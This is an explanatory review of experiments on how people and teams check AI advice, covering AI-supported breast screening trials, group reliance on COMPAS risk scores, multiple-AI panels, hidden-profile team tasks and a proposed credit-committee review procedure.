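When the AI reads first, the person who checks it may treat its marks differently from a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader's marks came from an AI in a random half of the cases and from one of five radiologists in the rest. The researchers revealed the source of the marks to the second readers in half of the cases and concealed it in the other half, independently of what the source was. All the marks were plain boxes, so their appearance did not reveal the source.

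| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the first reader alone | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Sensitivity of the final decision | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Specificity of the first reader alone | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Specificity of the final decision | 79.5% | 83.6% |

The AI raised more false alarms than a colleague did, and the second readers removed many of them, but not enough to offset the difference. The second readers also seem to have caught fewer missed cancers when the first reader was an AI than when it was a colleague. Perhaps the cancers the AI missed were harder to see, or its many boxes drew attention away from the rest of the image.

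When second readers knew who had read first, they corrected an error in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they did not. These are shares of all cases, not only those with errors, since the published test result matches 84 and 60 corrections in 440 cases each. The paper's abstract attributes the increase to learning that the first reader was an AI, but both percentages pool AI and human first reads, so they show only that knowing the source helped. The second readers had studied a one-page summary of how well the AI performed and how it usually failed, which they could apply only if they knew which marks were the AI's.

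Sossavi and colleagues also compared first reads that were equally right or wrong, and found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first than when a radiologist had. This was mostly because second readers were good at removing the AI's false alarms. The researchers interpret this as greater scrutiny of AI, but the AI's mistakes may just have been easier to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcifications and only 21% of those about harmless lumps. If radiologists rarely mark large calcifications by mistake, the AI would appear to receive more scrutiny even if second readers treated AI and human reads alike.

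The high share of cancers among the cases also affected the results. More than a third of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that radiologists flagged 34% of 758 mammograms in routine screening, while other radiologists flagged 59% of the same mammograms in a study set where half the cases showed cancer. Sossavi's comparison between AI-first and human-first reading is fair because both had the same mix of cases, but her recall rates would not hold in a real programme.

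### Sorting cases in the MASAI trial

The studies by Warren, Kelly and Sossavi reused old mammograms or ran the AI silently, so no woman's care depended on them. MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden, made real screening decisions for 105,934 women, who were randomly assigned to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 rather than replacing a reader. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were instructed to turn on the AI's marks only at the end of their own reading. They could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. They were told to recall women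 whose mammograms were in the highest-risk 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows show the trial's final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), with the numbers of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, because it counts cancers that screening failed to catch. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88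 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is an 18% increase, just within the 20% that the researchers had decided to tolerate. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings without raising the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, but it does not show that AI support lowered the rate.

AI support led to 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screen, and those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have done harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. The trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers. Finding a harmless cancer therefore raises sensitivity too, so the measure cannot distinguish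 the two groups. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were invasive and that AI support did not increase detection of the lowest-grade early type, which is evidence against a large excess of harmless findings.

MASAI found more cancers than ordinary double reading, while the NHS study, after arbitration, found hardly any more. One possible reason is that arbitrators in the NHS study weighed an AI recall as one opinion, whereas radiologists in MASAI were told to recall women with very high AI scores unless they could see that the score was wrong. This is only a hypothesis, since the studies also used different AI systems and the Swedish women in MASAI were screened about twice as often. MASAI tested the sorting, the marks and the recall instruction together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also involved only four sites, 16 radiologists and one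 make of mammography machine.

Sorting screening exams by AI score depends on the scores staying meaningful. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the 12.9% that the older version scored lower would have had a single reader. A software update can change how many cancers get a second human reader even if the rule stays the same. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening.

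### Where the screening results may not apply

The AI saved work in these studies by replacing one of two human readers, but most organisations have only one reviewer to begin with. If a bank with one loan officer per application added an AI as a second reader, and disagreements were as common as at the London centre, it would have 940 arbitrations per 10,000 applications. Assuming again that each arbitration takes as long as five reads, this would add 47% to the bank's reviewing time, though its decisions might become more accurate.

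A recall is also provisional. A woman recalled in error has an anxious wait and further tests, but those tests correct the mistake, so readers can flag doubtful cases fairly freely. No such test follows when a court rules against a debtor or an employer rejects an applicant, so the arbitrator has to get the decision right. Reading a screen can also wait. In the live NHS test, the median time from a woman's screen to her first human read was about two days, which would be far too long for a patient with bleeding inside the skull.

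Screening programmes can count their mistakes because cancer registries and the next round of mammograms reveal most of the cancers that readers missed. The figures of 93 and 2,307 could not have been calculated without this follow-up. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it could count how often its arbitrators overruled the AI but not how often they were right to do so. To find out, it would have to approve a random sample of disputed applications and accept some losses on them.

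Finally, both readers in screening answer the same yes-or-no question about the same standard images, so software can detect a disagreement automatically. Two summaries of a loan file, by contrast, can differ in dozens of details that don't matter and one that does, so someone has to decide which differences go to arbitration. That decision can go wrong in the same way as the original review.

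## Reviewing AI advice by group discussion

Screening programmes mostly reserve discussion for cases on which two readers disagree. A credit committee or a cancer board may discuss every case, with the AI's recommendation available from the start. Such a group can pool facts, which the next section covers. It can also correct an error that one member spots, or settle on the AI's answer because that is easiest to agree on. Experiments comparing groups with individuals have produced conflicting results about whether correcting errors or settling on the AI's answer is more common.

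### Groups and individuals judging the same defendants

Chiang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of individuals and groups. They asked 326 American online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, from eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race, current charge and previous crimes. The AI was COMPAS, a commercial risk score that several American states have used. Ninety-three people worked alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups, 49 of three people and 43 of two, which discussed each case in a chat room and had to agree on an answer.

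All participants saw COMPAS's prediction along with the defendant's profile, so nobody formed an opinion without it. They first practised on cases where they learned the true outcome and could see that COMPAS was right 62.5% of the time. They then judged six test cases and earned 40 cents for each correct answer. These cases came from a set of profiles on which COMPAS was right 56.7% of the time.

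| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not. Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, sensitivity to wrong predictions works out at about 0.26 for individuals and 0.24 for groups, both very poor. The criterion rose from 0.20 for individuals to 0.59 for groups. Discussion therefore made people more willing to accept the AI's answer but no better at telling when to accept it.

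Groups were 13 percentage points more accurate than individuals when COMPAS was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancel out when the AI is right on about 54% of cases, which is very close to COMPAS's actual accuracy. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, groups would be about ten points more accurate than individuals. People would probably behave differently with a better AI, but the lack of an overall difference here is not evidence that groups and individuals do equally well with any AI.

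Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about professional committees. Group members had little knowledge to share, since people in a pilot study without COMPAS were right only 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The comparison was also not perfectly random, because 22 of the 93 individuals had been due to join a group but found no partners within five minutes, and some groups lost members who dropped out or stopped taking part. However, the individuals and groups performed similarly in the practice cases.

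### Starting point and tiebreaker

Every discussion opened with a message from a "risk analysis bot" that gave COMPAS's prediction. Many groups began by agreeing or disagreeing with the prediction. In others, members analysed the defendant themselves and cited COMPAS only when it supported their view, and some groups never mentioned it.

Groups also used COMPAS to break ties. In one discussion of a defendant accused of stealing a car, one member leaned towards predicting another offence and a second disagreed. A third suggested that since they couldn't agree, they should "just go with the machine".

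Tie-breaking alone could explain why groups relied on COMPAS more than individuals did. Suppose each member would follow COMPAS 60% of the time, as individuals did, groups of three go with their majority, and pairs who disagree go with COMPAS. Groups of three would then follow it 65% of the time and pairs 84%, which averages 74% over the 92 groups, close to the observed 73%. The same calculation gives an over-reliance rate of 65% and an under-reliance rate of 23%, also close to what Chiang and colleagues found. This doesn't prove that groups behaved this way, because the calculation assumes that members' choices are unrelated, and the published chats are only examples, not a count of how groups settled disagreements. But it shows that groups could have relied on COMPAS more even if discussion didn't impair anyone's judgement. Chiang and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including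 anchoring on the prediction and pressure to agree with a member who keeps repeating it.

Letting an AI break ties can be a good rule if two people judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. The result is then a majority vote of three, as in the confirmation tree described earlier. In the COMPAS groups, however, both people had already seen the prediction. It could influence their votes and then break the tie, so the group in effect counted it more than once.

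One confident member could also turn a group against the prediction. In another chat, a member was ready to follow COMPAS until a colleague persuaded the group otherwise by pointing out that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first was as a juvenile. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's answer when no one has a strong opinion and reject it when someone objects strongly. The confidence ratings fit this explanation. When groups correctly rejected a wrong prediction, their members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals, a barely significant difference.

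### Fairness and credit

COMPAS wrongly predicted another offence for 44.4% of the Black defendants in the pool who did not reoffend, and for 11.1% of the white defendants who did not. Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, but their accuracy differed less by the defendant's race. Individuals were right on 48.4% of Black defendants and about 62% of white defendants, a gap of about 14 points. Groups were right on 56.9% and 58.7%, a gap of less than two points.

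Part of that improvement came from groups doing slightly worse than individuals on white defendants. Groups and individuals differed significantly on only this one of the three main fairness measures, with a p-value of 0.028. Correcting for testing three measures would raise the p-value to 0.084, above the usual limit of 0.05. The result is a reason to test fairness in other groups, but it doesn't establish that committees correct a biased AI.

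After learning the true outcomes, participants used a pie chart to divide the credit or responsibility for each decision. When a decision was correct, individuals gave themselves about 55% of the credit, compared with 50% for an equal split with the AI. Group members took almost exactly an equal share and gave the AI more credit than individuals did, but only when COMPAS had been right. For wrong decisions, groups and individuals did not differ significantly in how much responsibility they gave the AI.

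Chiang and colleagues also compared groups whose members had responded differently to race and type of charge in an earlier task with groups whose members thought more alike. The 13 more diverse groups followed COMPAS 60% of the time, and the other 79 followed it 75% of the time. The diverse groups were no more accurate, and when two defendants differed only in race, they tended to rate the white one as more likely to reoffend. The analysis was exploratory and included only 13 diverse groups, so it is weak support for choosing committee members by how they think.

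### Logic puzzles and quiz questions

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found that groups switched from a correct answer to an AI's wrong one less often than individuals did. Master's students, 22 working alone and the rest in groups of four, answered 19 logic puzzles with four options each. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers so that 13 were right, including the first nine. Every student recorded an answer before anyone saw the AI's.

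Individuals using the AI got 69.1% of the puzzles right, about the same as the AI's 68.4%. Groups that saw the AI's answer before discussing the puzzle got 79.0% right, and groups that discussed it first got 75.0%. The paper reports six groups, but its error totals and test statistics fit seven, three of which saw the AI's answer first. Either number is very small, and the groups' lead over the AI was not statistically significant.

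Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers improves performance more than anything else, but in the groups that talked first, most of the improvement came after the AI's answer appeared. Combining members' individual answers, with more weight for confident ones, left 38 errors on 76 puzzles. Discussion reduced that to 32. Errors then fell to 19 after the groups saw the AI's answer and talked for one more minute, so discussion may explain part of that drop too.

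It is still unclear whether the order of discussion and AI advice matters. The groups that saw the AI's advice first also started with better answers (58% right, compared with 50%) and had two minutes to discuss the advice, while the others had one. With three or four groups in each condition, a four-point difference could easily be due to the order, the better starting answers, the extra time or chance.

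In the quiz tournament described earlier, nine teams of up to three players worked with two AIs at a time, chosen from 16 whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Gor and colleagues found that, on the questions teams discussed, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have been right 59.4% of the time, and even someone who always knew which one to trust would have scored 77.6%.

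Teams kept 98% of their correct first answers, and Gor and colleagues put over-reliance at 1.7%. The 68% in the COMPAS groups measures something different, because Chiang and colleagues counted every case in which a group's final answer matched a wrong recommendation. Gor and colleagues counted correct answers that a team abandoned. In most cases where a team started with a correct answer, at least one AI had given the same answer, so the team had little reason to change. When neither AI supported a correct answer, teams abandoned it in eight of 62 cases (12.9%). Gor and colleagues write that over-reliance rose above 10% when the two AIs agreed on a wrong answer, but their detailed breakdown gives 0% for cases where the AIs agreed.

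In about half of the cases, the teams had no answer or were unsure of theirs, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. They were much less willing to change a wrong answer when an AI had given the same one. The rate of missed corrections in that situation was 64.5%, as reported earlier, though it comes from only 31 cases. In the 967 cases where no AI had confirmed the team's wrong answer, the rate was 2.0%.

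The tournament also tested whether a group can judge when to stop using an AI. On another type of question, the AIs could answer without asking their team, and a team could mute one for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and they got 79% of the gain available to someone who knew the results in advance. But in 73% of cases, teams muted an AI later than was ideal, after it had already had a chance to lose them points. A committee that waits until its members feel uneasy about a tool may also stop using it too late.

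### Why the results differ

The tournament had no individual players for comparison, so the conflict is between the COMPAS and puzzle experiments. It may be due to chance, because the puzzle experiment had only a handful of student groups, whereas Chiang and colleagues had 92. If both findings hold, four differences between the experiments might explain the conflict.

Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did when it was right 57% of the time, but less than individuals did when it was right 68% of the time. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain why groups sometimes relied on the AI more.

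Members' skill fits the results better. Working alone, the puzzle solvers scored far above the 25% expected from guessing, while the people predicting reoffending did no better than chance and had little reason to resist the AI. The tournament gives some further support, because strong teams tended to under-rely on the AIs and weak ones to over-rely. But it had only nine teams, and the other two experiments differed in task as well as skill.

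The results may also depend on whether a member can demonstrate the right answer. Someone who sees the rule behind a number puzzle can show it to the others, so one correct member is enough, but nobody can prove that a defendant will reoffend. Quiz questions fall in between, because a player can point out that an answer fits a clue but the others may not know the fact that makes it fit. This is a plausible explanation of all three results, though no experiment gave the same groups both tasks with demonstrable answers and tasks without them.

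The last possible explanation is that the puzzle solvers committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice and the COMPAS participants did not. This alone cannot explain why groups differed from individuals within either experiment, because both followed the same rule. But committing first could still help groups more, because a group whose members have written down their answers has several opinions that the AI did not influence, while a person working alone has one.

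The existing data therefore count against the AI's accuracy as a simple explanation, but they don't distinguish between the other three. To do that, researchers would need to have groups and individuals both solve puzzles and make forecasts with equally accurate AIs, with a random half recording their answers first. Until then, the COMPAS result is the better guide for a committee that makes forecasts, such as whether a borrower will default. The puzzle result is more relevant to a team checking a contract, where a member who finds the faulty clause can read it out to the others.

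### When several AIs advise one person

An organisation can also have one person decide with advice from several AIs. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people in Japan. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind: whether an American earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered first, then saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, each right on exactly 70% of the cases.

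On the income cases, average accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. On the dating cases, median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. The number of AIs made no significant difference on the reoffending cases, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

People responded strongly to whether a panel of three AIs was unanimous. The table covers cases in which a person's first answer differed from the panel's majority answer.

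| Three AIs | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a correct majority, panel unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to a correct majority, panel split | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority, panel unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority, panel split | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Unanimity among the AIs made people accept more correct advice and more wrong advice. Unanimous advice deserves extra weight only if the AIs make different mistakes. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a unanimous answer to a yes-or-no question is right 93% of the time. The AIs in this experiment were simple models built from the same 500 training cases, so their errors were probably related, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the advice was right. A hospital that runs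 one scan through three products trained on similar data is likely to have the same problem.

Tsuchiya and Baba argue that a single dissenting AI reduces the pressure to conform, and they recommend showing minority views. With five AIs, one dissenter lowered the share of people who switched to the majority from 67% to 38% on the reoffending cases and from 65% to 42% on the dating cases. The drop on the income cases was not significant. But on the reoffending cases, people also switched to correct majorities less often, 35% of the time instead of 68%. Their accuracy on cases where they had disagreed with the majority fell from 67% to 37%. The dissenter may not have caused the whole drop, because dissent was not randomly assigned and AIs are more likely to split over hard cases. The experiment provides evidence that people notice dissent, but little evidence that it leads them to the right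 answer. When the five AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve on people's first answers.

In another test, the researchers gave the three AIs human faces, names and a conversational style. This did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed the AIs' advice.

### Second opinions and devil's advocates

Getting a second opinion from a colleague takes less time than a meeting, because the colleague gives an answer without discussing it. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments with 428, 516 and 336 online workers, who saw an AI's recommendation while deciding whether film reviews were positive or negative.

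In the first two experiments, some workers also saw a second opinion on every review. They followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. The effect was stronger when the second opinions disagreed with the AI more often. In the first experiment, the second opinions took extra time and did not significantly change accuracy. The second experiment gave similar results whether the researchers said the opinion came from another person or another AI, so people seem to have responded to the disagreement itself.

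Lu and colleagues traced much of the problem to second opinions that contradicted correct recommendations. In the third experiment, they let workers decide when to ask for a second opinion. Workers who asked at least once over-relied less than comparable workers without the option, and did not under-rely more, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. This evidence is weaker than that from the first two experiments, because the workers who chose to ask may have been more careful anyway. Workers who had the option, whether or not they asked, again over-relied less and under-relied more overall.

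An AI devil's advocate would always argue against the recommendation, so it could give a committee the strong objection that some of the COMPAS groups lacked. None of the group experiments above included one, so the closest evidence comes from people working alone. In the news-sorting experiment by Ma and colleagues described earlier, an AI that objected to every answer made people doubt correct answers as well as wrong ones. Frequent disagreement had a similar effect on the film reviewers.

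A committee would probably react similarly if the advocate objected to everything. If the advocate only made the COMPAS groups as sceptical as the individuals, the groups would lose the advantage they would have had with an accurate AI. An advocate is more promising if it has to point to something that members can check, such as a missed payment in a bank statement. The committee could also use the advocate only when everyone already agrees with the AI and a mistake would be serious.

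### A procedure for a review meeting

The following procedure is written for a credit committee of three that reviews an AI's loan recommendations. No experiment has tested it as a whole, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

1. Send the committee only disputed or costly cases. The COMPAS groups used two or three people's time for each decision and were not significantly more accurate than individuals.

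2. Have each member record an answer and the main reason for it before seeing the AI's recommendation. The puzzle groups and quiz teams gave answers first and the COMPAS groups did not, but no experiment has isolated the effect of this step in groups. It at least preserves opinions that the AI has not influenced.

3. Let members give their reasons before the chair reveals the recommendation, starting with anyone in the minority. The COMPAS chats opened with the AI's prediction, and many groups then organised their discussion around it. The puzzle experiment could not settle which order is better, so this step is a precaution.

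4. Reveal the recommendation together with its evidence, and ask one member to check that evidence against the loan file. Quiz teams abandoned wrong answers more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues, and law students in the court study did well with quotations from the case file.

5. If the AI agrees with the committee, ask whether it reached its answer without seeing the members' opinions. If a second AI disagrees, discuss its reasons before closing the case. Quiz teams kept a wrong answer in 20 of the 31 cases where one AI had repeated it and the other had the right one.

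6. Let any member ask for a second opinion or a devil's advocate, but don't provide one for every case. When second opinions appeared every time, people rejected more good advice along with the bad.

7. Agree in advance how to settle a deadlock. The AI can break the tie if members recorded their answers before seeing its recommendation and if past cases show that it is usually right when they disagree. Otherwise the case should go to a more senior person who hasn't seen the recommendation.

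8. Record the members' first answers, the AI's answer and the final decision, and compare them with the outcome once it is known. Quiz teams became much better at choosing between two disagreeing AIs as the tournament went on, picking the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% later. A credit committee may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so it will need old loans with known outcomes to get the same practice.

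## How AI aids change coordination in a team

Much review work passes between people who rarely meet. When a patient has a head scan, the emergency doctor knows how the patient fell, the radiologist knows what the images show, and a clinical safety officer knows which mistakes the AI tool has made this month. To coordinate, they need to know who knows what, who does what and who tells whom, and to share an understanding of the situation. An AI aid can affect all of these. If the emergency doctor asks a chatbot about the scan instead of calling the radiologist, the radiologist may never hear about the fall.

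Psychologists use the term transactive memory for a system in which team members remember different things and know whom to ask for the rest. A radiologist doesn't have to memorise the rules on blood thinners if she knows the pharmacist has. *Toward a Science of Human–AI Teaming for Decision Making*, a framework from Carnegie Mellon University, treats memory, attention and reasoning as processes that people and AI can share. But an AI can safely take over part of a team's memory only if the other members know which part it holds.

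Little research examines how AI aids change coordination in a team, because most experiments involve one person at a time. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) sorted studies by type of team, and the largest group (18 studies, or 34%) had one AI assisting one person.

### When nobody holds all the evidence

Researchers use hidden-profile tasks to test how well teams pool knowledge. Each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the best option becomes clear only when the team combines its facts. In one such task, a three-member committee chooses an airline pilot from four candidates, and each member sees only six of the ten facts about each candidate.

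| Candidate | On one member's sheet | On all three sheets together |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |
| Alpha, Beta and Delta, each | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Gamma is the best candidate but looks the worst to every member. Teams often fail at such tasks because they argue from their initial preferences and keep discussing facts everyone already has. They also give less weight to facts that only one member can vouch for.

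In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 215 students in 81 teams. The students memorised their sheets, then had up to 30 minutes to agree on a candidate. Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that had all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. In the remaining teams, two people worked with a chatbot that had only the third member's sheet and recommended one of the wrong candidates. The researchers did not tell the students how much information the chatbot had.

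| | People only | AI with all the facts | AI with one member's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose Gamma | 7 of 25 (28%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Facts on every sheet that the team mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Facts on only one sheet that the team mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

Guessing would have produced 25% correct choices, so only the fully informed AI made a real difference. It brought up facts that only one member would otherwise have known, and it made teams less dependent on their first impressions. At least one member had preferred Gamma, the correct choice, before the discussion in six of the seven successful teams without AI and in all eight successful teams with the partly informed AI. With the fully informed AI, success did not depend significantly on whether anyone had initially preferred Gamma.

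However, the fully informed AI removed the need for teams to pool their knowledge more than it helped them do so. It had every fact and was instructed to compare good points with bad, so a team that accepted its recommendation would have correctly chosen Gamma. Nine teams still chose someone else. How teams used the AI may have mattered. Of the 22 teams that got it to list all its facts, 18 chose Gamma, compared with one of the six that did not. Teams decided for themselves what to ask, so the ones that asked for the full list may just have been more careful.

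The partly informed AI had eight facts that nobody else on the team had, two in Gamma's favour and six against the other candidates. Teams questioned this AI more often, asked it for advice more often and trusted it less than teams with the fully informed AI. They followed its recommendation 41% of the time, compared with 79% for the fully informed AI, though these shares exclude a few teams from each group. Zercher and colleagues argue that people became suspicious because nobody could confirm the facts that only the AI had. They describe the result as new asymmetries, in which teams treat the AI's information differently from a colleague's.

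That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. The two AIs differed in their recommendations as well as their information. The partly informed AI's recommendation was wrong, so teams were right to doubt it, but they still needed to keep the AI's facts, and few managed to do both. According to the paper, both AIs also reduced the bias towards shared facts. However, while teams with the partly informed AI mentioned more facts, both shared and unshared, the proportion of each was the same as in teams without AI.

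The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member*, a summary of the experiment for businesses, advises giving the AI access to the relevant data and making sure people can verify its contributions. Giving it all the relevant data is hard. No hospital system contains everything the emergency doctor noticed at the bedside, so an AI at work will usually be closer to the partly informed AI in the experiment. A team can still ask which records the AI has access to, and ask for facts before a recommendation. The participants were students making a single decision with an old model, whereas a team that works with the same aid every day may learn what information it has and lacks.

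### Getting another department's knowledge from an AI

An AI may also supply general expertise that would normally come from a colleague. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested this in a one-day online workshop on new products at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. The 776 employees in the analysis worked on real needs of their business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side.

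Individuals with AI produced work of about the same quality as pairs without it. Without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. Staff who used AI produced balanced proposals whatever their background, and reported more positive emotions.

At the ideas stage, AI can replace some of what a colleague from another department contributes. This is useful if the two departments struggle to find time to meet, as the company's executives said theirs did. The experiment used experienced staff and real business problems, so it is more relevant to workplaces than most of the laboratory studies. However, four of the eleven authors worked for the company, which also gave money to the Harvard institute involved, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

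The experiment does not show that AI can replace a colleague as a checker, because the researchers measured the quality of proposals, not how many of the AI's mistakes people caught. A commercial manager's proposal might be well balanced and still depend on a claim about an ingredient that any R&D colleague would know to be false. A one-day workshop also cannot show whether people who get another department's knowledge from an AI gradually forget whom to ask when the AI is wrong.

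### Replacing a member of the team

Employees at Procter & Gamble used AI as extra help. An organisation can also automate one team member's job, and the others then have to fit their work around the machine's. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski studied this in a laboratory experiment, *Super Mario Meets AI* (2025). According to the summary by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, the team's overall performance fell even when the AI was better at the task than a person. They attribute the drop to lower trust and failures of coordination.

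Replacing a team member with a more accurate AI can make the team worse if coordination suffers. Suppose two people prepare a loan file, which is usable only if each does her part correctly and the two parts fit together. One gets her part right 90% of the time and the other 80%, and their parts fit together in 95% of files. If these are independent, about 68% of the files are usable. The bank then replaces the weaker partner with an AI that gets its part right 95% of the time. But the AI doesn't know the partners' unwritten understanding about who telephoned the employer, so the parts now fit together in only 75% of files. The share of usable files falls to about 64%.

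A bank that compared the AI only with the person it replaced would have expected an improvement, so it should test the whole team on complete cases for long enough to see whether the remaining member adapts. Zercher and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams with an AI tended to communicate and coordinate less effectively than human teams. They add that findings on overall performance conflict, and that many of those studies used written scenarios or a hidden person playing the AI.

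### How an AI's manner affects the discussion

Coordination also depends on people being willing to speak. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, studied this with 905 people in 572 groups of three. The groups talked by text for ten minutes about an ethical dilemma, a piece of creative writing or how to rank survival equipment. In some groups, one or two members were AIs, which the researchers instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. All members appeared under the names Kevin, Stuart and Bob, and the people did not know that some might be AIs.

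Contrarian AIs lowered the quality of the discussion and people's psychological safety (their sense that they could speak up without being embarrassed or punished). Supportive AIs improved the discussion without affecting psychological safety. Participants were poor at telling which team members were AIs, and the effects remained after the researchers adjusted for how well people could tell.

This is another reason for a committee to use an AI devil's advocate sparingly. A junior radiologist who expects an argument every time she speaks may keep a doubt to herself, and she may be the only one who has it. But people might mind the objections less if they know that they come from software instructed to object. The results also don't mean that a supportive AI is the safe choice for review, since it may encourage someone who is mistaken.

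### Fewer questions between colleagues

A team lead will probably first see these changes in how often colleagues consult one another. An AI answers in seconds, while a colleague may be busy or may think the question foolish, so people take some questions to the AI instead. Some of these questions would only have interrupted the colleague, and avoiding them saves time. Others would also have given the colleague useful information. If a loan officer asks an AI about an address instead of asking the fraud team, the fraud team doesn't learn that someone is using the address again.

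Zercher and colleagues cite work by Bienefeld and colleagues suggesting that information from an AI can lead team members to share more rather than less. Because sharing may rise or fall, a team lead should measure it, for example by counting consultations per 100 cases for a month before the aid arrives and a month after. If the number falls, the next step is to find out whether the team is losing information it needs.

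A team lead can use seeded errors to test whether people who have an AI aid still ask colleagues for information the aid lacks. The lead could give a loan officer an application that the model recommends approving, with an address that the fraud team has linked to three false applications. The officer can catch the error only by asking the fraud team, which makes this a small hidden-profile task. The lead should also include some applications where asking would reveal nothing, to see whether officers recognise when a question is worth the time. Comparing officers who have the AI with officers who don't would show whether the aid stops them asking.

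### Everyone working from one summary

An AI summary quickly gives everyone on a team the same information, but also the same gaps. Suppose three people each read a patient's full file, and each has a 20% chance of missing an allergy. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they instead read an AI summary that leaves out the allergy 5% of the time, the summary is more reliable than any one reader. But whenever it omits the allergy, all three miss it, so the team misses the allergy 5% of the time, about six times as often as before.

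If one of the three also reads the original file, the figure falls to 1% (5% × 20%). One independent reader therefore provides most of the protection, and this takes far less work than having everyone read everything. In practice, people will tend to miss the same things, so three readers of the full file will do somewhat worse than 0.8%, and the summary's disadvantage will be smaller. The person reading the original should read it before the summary, so that the summary doesn't bias their judgment.

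A shared summary also makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a committee starts with even odds that an applicant will repay, and the facts in a summary raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Three members read the summary and each reports 80%. If the chair treats these as three independent opinions, she multiplies the odds and gets 64 to 1, or more than 98%. But all three members relied on the same facts, so the probability is still 80%.

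*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyses this mistake mathematically for one person working with one AI. If the person correctly allows for the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own, the two together are at least as accurate as either alone. If she ignores the overlap, they can be less accurate than she would be alone, and a more capable AI can reduce their accuracy further. One proposed remedy is to train the AI to supply what the person lacks. The paper does not cover larger teams, but a committee whose members all read the same summary also has overlapping evidence. The chair can reduce the problem by asking each member what they checked outside the summary and giving less weight to agreement among those who checked nothing else.

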